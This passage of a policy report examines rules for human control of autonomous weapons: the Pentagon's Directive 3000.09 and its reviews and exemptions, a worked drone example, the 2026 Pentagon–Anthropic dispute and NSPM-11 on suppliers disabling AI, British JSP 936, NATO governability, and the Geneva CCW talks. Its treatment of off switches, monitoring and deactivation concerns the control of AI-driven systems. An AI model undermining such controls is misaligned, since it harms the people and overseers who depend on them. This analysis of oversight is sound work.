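The 2023 text drops that rule but keeps part of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode, so a drone built to pick its own targets after losing contact would need review. The Department of Defense also requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming or degraded communications. But designers now depend on what reviewers will accept, whereas the old rule was a definite requirement that a tester could check by switching off the radio.

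### Testing and senior review

When a weapon acts faster than its operator can think, most of the checking has to happen before anyone uses it. The directive requires engineers to verify that the hardware and software work as specified, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They must test again after software changes to confirm that safety features still work. Since 2023, the military services have also had to monitor fielded weapons for changes in their design or surroundings that call for new tests.

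The older text required these measures to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, whereas the newer one asks for "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, which it is, but no finite number of trials can rule out a rare error. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of attacking the wrong object in any one trial. It will get through n independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, testers need enough trials that a weapon with exactly that error rate would rarely pass them all:

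0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

That is nearly 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, in conditions similar to those of a future war. The directive does not name an acceptable error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

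Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

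At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its limits, and, since 2023, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. At the second review, they need evidence from demonstrations and tests, including evidence that operators understand the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

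The officials can thus stop a dangerous weapon years before it could hurt anyone, and they do not have to decide while under attack. But they judge a planned use, and wars rarely go as planned. The 2023 revision therefore requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It also set up a working group to advise on which weapons need review, and it requires programmes to document any claim to an exemption. Scharre explains that under the old buying process, nobody had to ask whether a weapon needed review.

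The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials could request a waiver, but it could not cover the legal review. The revised text lets any one of four officials request a waiver and drops the exception for legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review. Scharre sees the waiver as, in effect, an escape clause from the whole approval process.

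It is hard to judge how strict the reviewers are in practice, because the public has no way of knowing whether they have ever rejected a weapon. In the months after the revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still saying little three years later.

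### Which weapons escape senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the approval of the senior officials:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

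The rules on human judgment, testing and interfaces still apply to all of them.

The exemption for defensive weapons depends on speed and the type of target. These weapons may attack only "materiel" (equipment), but Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles as permitted targets, and those usually have people inside. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

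The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Scharre explains that the old text required the supervised weapon to be at the same site as the people it protected, so someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new text allows networked defence, in which the weapon and the people it protects are in different places. Supervisors may then depend entirely on a data link that can fail at the same time as the weapon.

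The directive gives defenders of uncrewed vessels even more freedom, because it does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. A navy with many robotic ships has reason to want this, since it cannot put a sailor on each one to switch the weapon off. Yet the argument for automatic fire is weaker here than on a crewed warship, because the navy loses only a machine if the weapon fires too late, while a mistaken shot may kill the crew of a passing aircraft.

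A weapon can qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption even if its operator selects targets from a list that software has produced, and the directive does not specify how carefully the operator must check the list. The software itself may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The choice of targets would then be subject to the same testing and review as the missile that hits them. Many more programmes would also need review, including some that only sort intelligence, so officials would have to distinguish analysis from targeting.

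### The "governable" principle

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 directive applies all five to AI in weapons. Governability matters most for human intervention because it requires engineers to build AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to make it possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

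This goes further than the limits on time and area because it also covers a weapon that misbehaves within them. It also links stopping a system to noticing that something is wrong, which matters because an off switch would not have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had no reason to use it.

The wording does not specify who or what must notice a problem. A designer could satisfy it with an operator who watches a video feed, or with software that aborts an attack when its confidence drops. Automatic aborts work within milliseconds and without a radio link, but the software will not abort if it is wrong despite high confidence. A person with a different source of information might catch that error. The principle does not require such a person, and it sets no deadline for detection or shutdown.

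### A hypothetical drone under the rules

Suppose an artillery unit wants a drone that finds and destroys mobile rocket launchers. The commander enters a type of launcher, a search area of 25 square kilometres and a time limit of 30 minutes. The drone then searches by camera and dives into the first vehicle its software identifies as a launcher.

Under the directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon because a type of launcher is not a specific target group. None of the exemptions applies, so it needs both senior reviews. If an operator instead selected three particular launchers on a video feed and the drone only homed in on them, it would be semi-autonomous and need neither review. A version that offers both modes needs review.

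| Stage | What a person can do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Three officials approve or reject the design | Formal development cannot begin |
| Before fielding | Three officials examine the tests, training and interface | The unit does not receive the drone |
| Before launch | The commander sets the target type, area and duration | The drone stays on the ground |
| During the search | The operator follows its status and can deactivate it while the link holds | The drone continues to search |
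| At the moment of attack | The operator can cancel if the design provides for it and there is time | The drone attacks |
| When a limit is reached | The operator can give further input | The drone must break off |
| After the mission | Engineers study the data, then correct and retest the software | The same error can recur |

If the operator does nothing before launch, there is no strike. After launch, the drone can search and attack without further action from the operator until it reaches its time limit, when inaction again prevents a strike. If jamming cuts the link after ten minutes, the drone may keep looking for targets during the remaining twenty, provided its reviewers accepted that behaviour. The 2012 version of the directive would not have prevented this, because its rule on lost links covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

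The area limit does much of the work. Say the box contains eight civilian trucks that resemble launchers, and the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each one. If the drone inspects them all and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7%

At the same density, a box of 100 square kilometres contains 32 trucks, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5%. A commander who knows before launch that the trucks are there can shrink the box, move it or require an operator to select the target. If a convoy of trucks drives into the box after launch, only a working link and an alert operator can help, and the directive does not guarantee either of them.

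### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an American AI company that supplied it, over who may set such limits. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. Pentagon officials answered that law and policy already dealt with both uses, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces conduct operations. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk,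 and the company challenged the decision in court.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that its testing and senior review are meant to catch an unreliable model, so it didn't need a supplier to do so. But the department conducts those reviews in secret and can waive them, and a contractual limit would have given someone outside the department a say.

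That was also the objection to it, because a supplier that can block the use of a system holds an intervention point outside the chain of command and answers to its owners instead of to a commander or an elected government. The supplier may know the model's weaknesses better than the users do, but it usually knows far less about the battle. A technical block in the middle of an operation could leave troops without a tool they were relying on.

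### The order for a new directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that would remove this kind of control from suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. It also bars companies from making material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could still repair a faulty model with permission.

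The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but they must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum replaces one that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

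Although the memorandum emphasizes speed, it also requires the armed forces to keep control of their AI systems, which must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the principle of governability. The White House also told agencies to give priority to research on these properties and ordered standard methods for testing AI. It did not mention appropriate levels of human judgment, and it told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It left the Pentagon to decide questions such as whether a second review by three senior officials is an unnecessary barrier.

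The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it on 24 July, and searches of public sources in early December found neither a new text nor any report that the Pentagon had issued one. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, and nobody outside the government can yet know whether the update will change the standard of human judgment, the senior review or the exemptions.

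### Objections in Congress

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might respond by withdrawing the bases and overflight rights that American forces need. An adversary could have a motive to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people, because the United States might lose access to a whole country after one incident.

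The senator asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems. Another was whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. NOTUS reported later in June that Gallego had not yet heard back from Hegseth's office.

Gallego was objecting to a text that did not yet exist, and a faster process is not necessarily worse. Horowitz, who had led the previous revision, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons that kill their own soldiers, but the Patriot shootdowns, which followed years of warnings, suggest that these reasons are not always enough.

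Horowitz nevertheless wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and a deputy secretary could waive its requirements only if Congress allowed it. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that, according to NOTUS, would prohibit the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

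The bill's planning clause goes further than the directive in that it covers how an attack comes about, so it could apply to software that recommends targets even when a person fires an ordinary missile. But the bill borrows the directive's standard of an appropriate level of judgment without defining it. Planners might claim to have met that standard whether they spent an hour on each target or only glanced at the list. The duty to report incidents may prove more useful, because it would give Congress evidence about how the weapons behave that the senior reviews have never provided.

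The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June. Its provisions would also have to survive negotiations with the House of Representatives, and the president would have to sign them into law.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rules remained unsettled, the Pentagon began to reorganise its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Establishing a new unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary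 can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of an armed service. With those powers, it could influence which weapons the forces buy and how quickly they enter use. Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing autonomous weapons, submitting them for senior review and certifying their operators. If the new command develops its own drones, an updated directive will have to assign it the same duties.

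## British and NATO rules, and the case for intervening earlier

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, but British rules apply to nearly all the AI that the armed forces use, including software that recommends targets. The British rules require the people responsible for each system to work out where a person should intervene and to meet a standard called "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the kind and timing of involvement depend on the system and its use.

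### What the 2022 policy allows

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) made this the standard for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise such a weapon while it works or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry chooses case by case, and warns that real-time supervision can restrict a system unnecessarily. It gives the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, where the ship's defences may have to fire before a person could react.

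The ministry also says that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. This is narrower than a promise to keep a person in the loop, because it rules out only weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and setting limits in advance can count as involvement. Britain could therefore field a weapon that picks its own targets, which the Pentagon would class as autonomous, without contradicting this statement.

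In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign saw some progress in the government's acceptance that there is a line machines should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail. The Ministry of Defence's outside ethics advisers, who had played no part in writing the policy on autonomous weapons, also discussed the wording. According to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022), they noted a "subtle change of focus" and thought that "bounded autonomy" would be a key way to manage systems that adapt.

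### JSP 936 and the people it holds responsible

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the policy into working rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually known as JSP (Joint Service Publication) 936. JSP 936 ties the British standard to "meaningful human control", the phrase that many states and campaigners prefer, and treats context-appropriate involvement as the means of achieving it. In the rules, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice.

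For every agreed use of a system, somebody must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the use changes, the team must review both. The result is close to a written register of human intervention points. Such a rule might have helped in 2003, when commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby, which changed the effect of an order to make them ready.

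The level of approval for each use depends on its risk, which teams rate by how likely and how severe an ethical harm would be. A critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A major risk goes to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay with the service or other large organisation that owns the project. AI that helps to deliver physical force gets special attention, and the ministry's AI policy unit must see it if the risk is high enough.

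A weakness of the rating is that teams assess the risk that would remain if every safeguard were in place and working as intended. Suppose a team judges that a drone poses a major risk on its own but only a moderate one with an operator who can cancel its attacks. The team can then seek approval at the lower level, assuming that the operator will cancel the bad attacks. That rating is only as reliable as the evidence that operators catch such errors. The Patriot crews could also have stopped their missiles, but they saw no reason to.

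JSP 936 spreads responsibility beyond the operator by requiring managers to name the people responsible for each thing that contributes to an outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Under the 2022 policy, a duty holder, the person formally answerable for a system's risks, should accept the system only if satisfied that they can exercise enough control. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its projects have proper checks. The organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

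Among the other things that a team must work out and document are:

- the conditions in which the system has shown acceptable performance
- the division of tasks between people and machine, in every mode
- the decisions that senior leaders took about ethical risks, with their evidence
- the origin of the training data.

Some of the measures that would help the operator are only recommendations. An expert "should" check AI output that supports a risky decision, and the team "should" identify other sources of information when software advises an operator. The rulebook sets no minimum time for a veto. The cover note calls the whole document "the aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. But if a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until people at the right level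 have reviewed it.

### How NATO's principle differs

NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One is governability, which closely resembles the American principle of the same name. The five British principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. None is called governability, but the UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and its rules on limits, monitoring and withdrawal cover much of what governability requires.

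A weapon can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Governability concerns what people can do to a system, while the British standard concerns the part they actually play. A drone with an excellent off switch but nobody assigned to watch it could count as governable but fail the British test. A missile with no radio link could meet the British test because it searches only a small area of sea for five minutes, even though nobody could deactivate it after launch.

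This matters when allies share systems. Before British forces use foreign AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain exports its own AI, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the buyer will use it in line with that policy. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard that might spare each ally from repeating the others' checks. Certifiers will need more than the principle of governability, though. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that such principles matter only as far as engineers build them into a system.

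### One ship's defences, from requirements to review

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, show how engineers might do that. Both work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but their paper is research and not ministry policy. They draw on a NATO research group's six dimensions of human control. These largely overlap with the five conditions for an effective intervention, but add freedom of choice, meaning how many of the possible courses of action are open to the person. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and people can strengthen or weaken it at any stage, from the first requirements to the review after a mission.

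The ministry's example of a ship facing hypersonic missiles can be carried through those stages. The figures here are invented.

**Requirements.** The NATO group drafted model requirements with blanks for each project to fill. One is that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand what is happening, decide and act. Suppose the ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 1.7 kilometres a second. The software needs 4 seconds to track and classify it, the launcher needs 2 seconds, and the interceptor must fly for 6. The time left for a person is

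25 / 1.7 − 4 − 2 − 6 = 2.7 seconds

In a simulator, trained sailors take 8 seconds to read the display and cancel a wrong shot, so a veto during the attack would fail the requirement. The team learns this years before the ship sails. Boardman and McNeish call such a veto "nominal" human control because the person is there mainly to satisfy a policy.

At the design stage, the team moves the control to an earlier point. The system may fire automatically only at objects approaching faster than 1,200 metres a second, and needs a sailor's approval for anything slower. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, and even fast fighters fly well below the limit. This guards against a mistake like the loss of the Tornado, which could never fly this fast. But if a missile slowed below the limit on its final approach, the system would have to wait for a sailor's approval before firing.

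**Training data.** Few recordings of real hypersonic attacks exist, so the developers have to simulate some. Under JSP 936 they should check simulated data carefully, since software may respond to features that a person would ignore. They may also need to give rare objects extra weight in the data. But if half the training examples are missiles, the software may treat missiles as common and raise too many false alarms unless the developers correct for it. The people who choose the examples therefore influence the decision to fire, which is why JSP 936 calls for someone to be accountable for the data.

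**Testing.** A separate team tests the software on data that the developers have not used. They concentrate on edge cases, such as objects just above and below the speed limit, two aircraft whose tracks cross, and a jammed radar. They must also show that the system behaves safely in conditions it was not designed for.

During mission planning, before the ship enters dangerous waters, the captain chooses the sector and hours in which automatic fire is allowed. The captain is in a very different position from a sailor who has to judge a single shot.

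| Dimension of control | Sailor during the attack | Captain beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can only cancel | Can set the sector and the hours, or leave automatic fire off |
| Changing the system's behaviour | One button | Several settings |
| Time | 2.7 seconds | Hours |
| Understanding the situation | Current but thin: one fast symbol | Fuller but older: planned flights, known enemy weapons |
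| Understanding the system | Training, and whatever the display shows | Test results and advice from engineers |
| Predicting its behaviour | Almost no time to do so | Good in tested conditions, poor outside them |

The captain has the advantage on almost every line. The exception is that the captain's knowledge goes out of date.

**Use.** The crew must then notice when conditions no longer match the captain's assumptions, and switch off automatic fire. A friendly ship joining the group would be a good reason to do so, because its interceptors may fly faster than 1,200 metres a second and look like an attack. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control when several systems interact.

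In the review afterwards, engineers compare the radar tracks with what was actually in the air. If they find a false track that lasted half a second, they could make the software wait for more radar returns before it fires. That would use up some of the 2.7 seconds, and they would have to test the new version for new errors.

Boardman and McNeish add that real-time supervision can be difficult even when speed is not a problem, because one crew may have too many systems to watch or the information may be too complex to follow. In such cases, they write, the only feasible control may be indirect or exercised beforehand.

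### The argument for deciding in advance

Some writers go further and see late approval as the weakest safeguard. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues this in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He imagines soldiers who have a report linking a threat to a white van and then see one. They look for clues in how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on a great deal of data, he thinks a frightened and exhausted soldier is unlikely to do better.

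Soldiers also have to decide how sure they need to be before they fire, and Santoro thinks commanders should settle this beforehand. The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile, W the harm of a wrongful strike and M the harm of letting a real attacker through. A strike does less harm than holding fire if

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + M)

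If commanders consider a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed attacker, soldiers must be more than 90% sure that a target is an attacker before they fire. Without a common rule, one soldier might fire at 60% and another hold back at 95%. The law of war limits the threshold commanders may set, but within those limits it is reasonable for them to set it once, in calm conditions, and to take responsibility for it.

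However, the rule does not ensure that p is correct. If software reports 95% for vans that are hostile only 60% of the time, it will consistently pass the commanders' test and kill innocent people. Santoro's argument applies to an operator who has "no more information than the system itself", not to a soldier who has just heard on the radio that a family is fleeing in a white van.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University give another reason to distrust late approval in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They point out that by the time a person has to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. For example, a commander might have to approve an attack on a bridge after the software has sent every available drone towards it. The commander could still refuse, but could no longer choose the supply depot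 that the software ranked fourth. Requiring approval for each earlier step would restore that choice but sacrifice the speed that made the software attractive.

Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and as weights that set how much each goal matters. They describe the software's behaviour as a spectrum, in which slow-changing elements, such as the aim of the mission and the rules of engagement, have a low frequency and quick reactions to local events have a high one. A weighting function, W(f), acts on the system's activity, A(f), to produce its governed behaviour, S(f). For example, it could damp a drone's tendency to chase new targets while preserving its orders to guard a road.

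This is not yet a specification. Annett and Giordano report no tests, and they define S(f) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. Weighting also suits preferences better than prohibitions. A weight can make a drone favour short routes, but commanders need a fixed rule to forbid it from attacking a hospital that has kept its legal protection.

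Annett and Giordano do not want to abolish late checks either. *Losing the Loop* (2026), published a week earlier, includes compulsory human approval when a conflict is about to escalate past a defined threshold, along with records that an auditor can follow. They argue for adding earlier control and saving human attention for the decisions where it matters most.

### The argument for judgment at the moment of force

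*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a day in August 2009 when Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His men had been fighting in the mountains for twenty hours, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

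Ramos thinks AI might have helped by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the lethal decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from behaviour and social cues, while a computer compares patterns of pixels: "AI computes; it does not judge." On responsibility, he says that as soon as he learned of the mistake, he told his commander the decision had been his.

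Santoro would reply that this story supports his side, because a trained leader with every advantage made a terrible mistake under stress, which is when Santoro expects human judgment to fail. He also thinks responsibility can extend to designers and buyers. Military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, so an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more blame than one who followed sound procedures. Annett and Giordano are less confident that responsibility can be extended this way. They list diffusion of responsibility, in which so many people contribute that nobody feels answerable, among the risks of highly autonomous systems.

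Ramos's best answer is that more data will not solve every problem, because an enemy on the ground tries to look like something else and can learn to evade a rule fixed in advance. If a model treats vans that stop near checkpoints as suspicious, attackers will stop elsewhere, and the model will keep wrongly flagging the delivery drivers who still stop there until someone retrains it. A soldier can adapt sooner. Still, his claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment goes further than his evidence supports. One battle cannot establish what future software will be unable to do, and the practical case for a human decision holds without that claim.

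His account also shows the limits of a late check. His sources all agreed and were all wrong, much as two Patriot batteries agreed on a missile that probably never existed. Ramos had authority, experience and a working radio, but no source of information that could have contradicted the others. A model given the same reports, or a second officer reading them, would not necessarily have done better.

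Santoro does keep a role for people during operations. He wants them to watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, instead of second-guessing each target. This could work well for a system that makes thousands of harmless decisions a day. It works badly for one that makes a few lethal ones. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrongful strikes from 1% to 5%. The chance that the next 20 strikes include no wrongful one is

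0.95^20 = 36%

So the monitors could easily see nothing unusual for weeks, and by the time a pattern appeared, people would already have been killed. A check on each strike might save the first victim.

The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the ship in the example operates. Santoro objects to late approval as the *primary* safeguard. They disagree about a street full of civilians, where the better answer depends on whether the person giving late approval has information that the designers and the software lacked, and has time to act on it. If so, removing that person loses a real chance to prevent a death. If the person sees only the software's conclusion, a late check adds little, and better data and tighter limits will probably save more lives. Experiments can measure how often people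 catch errors when they do have useful information.

Earlier control again raises the question behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because many of the people who choose training data and set weights work for private companies. Wei and Shu therefore want the state to own the software layer that holds constraints, thresholds and records, so that it can replace a supplier's model without losing control of the rules. They would also keep human approval as the final step and would not let a model's output trigger an attack directly.

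### British adoption and British oversight in 2026

Britain has been adopting military AI quickly. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the government's new Defence Investment Plan gives over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed on 22 September.

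The Ukrainian agreement is a good test of the British approach, because it brings in foreign data at a stage where errors are easy to miss. Data from a real war is far better than guesswork, but a model trained to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do poorly in another climate or against another enemy. Under JSP 936, teams must document where the data came from, and a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

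The British Army is using AI agents and language models to support soldiers in Estonia under a programme called Project Asgard, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, wants to change headquarters from people enabled by technology to "technology enabled by people". The campaign group Drone Wars objects in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* that Asgard may be able to find tanks on an open plain during an exercise, but most wars take place in crowded and confusing cities.

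Cole and Wilkinson fear that rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide, and call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry applies its rules. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises similar concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The trade body techUK argues in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that Britain's main gap is in its ability to test whether systems work under realistic and hostile conditions. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that recent reforms have sped up buying without adapting it to a technology whose behaviour can change after delivery.

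JSP 936 already requires much of the testing that critics want, since teams "must" test a system across the conditions in which it will operate. But it also allows organisations to fall short while they plan how to comply, and outsiders cannot see how many are doing so. A law or a public register would do more to change that than another principle would.

Before these criticisms appeared, the UK Ministry of Defence said in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that the government was working with technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society to develop suitable policies and controls. The ministry then published JSP 936, followed by a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). UK Defence Journal reported that every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Parliament can question these officers,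 but it would learn more from a count of the systems they have delayed, restricted or withdrawn.

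## The Geneva talks and other international commitments

Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 bind only the forces of the governments that issued them, and those governments can rewrite them. A treaty would be harder to change and could cover other countries' weapons. Governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it will be binding.

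### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or hard to confine to combatants. It has a general framework and separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including states that build autonomous weapons. Those states can therefore join the talks without fear of being outvoted.

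Governments have bypassed this rule before. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, supporters of a ban negotiated the 1997 treaty outside it, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and they might well stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way.

In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it for more than two years. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing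 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", aptly seems to question whether the consensus reflected real agreement.

### Which weapons the report covers

The chair's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

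According to a United Nations transcript, the chair gave an interpretation of the final wording shortly before the group adopted the report. Under that interpretation, whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can attack either with or without approval is therefore covered, even if its owners promise always to require approval. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses, much as the Pentagon's directive does.

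The description does not cover decision-support software that only recommends targets to a person, so even a strict treaty based on it would leave such software unregulated.

### Limits on targets, time and area

At the start of the group's final week, its draft listed four measures for exercising human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to keep them. Delegations disagreed about all four. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records their main objections.

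| Draft measure | What delegations wanted to change |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal and ethical questions | China called "responsible" subjective but was willing to accept it. The United States wanted an assessment of expected effects, including civilian harm |
| Limits on the types of target, duration, area, scale and number of engagements | China wanted to name only the types of target. The chair proposed dropping the number of engagements, which Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted back |
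| Only a human may change the targets or the mission | The United States found this problematic in law and in practice. Israel said lawful updates could occur within preset limits. Belgium wanted the human to be someone operating the system |
| The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | The United States wanted this only "to the extent feasible". China wanted designers to build it in "as needed" |

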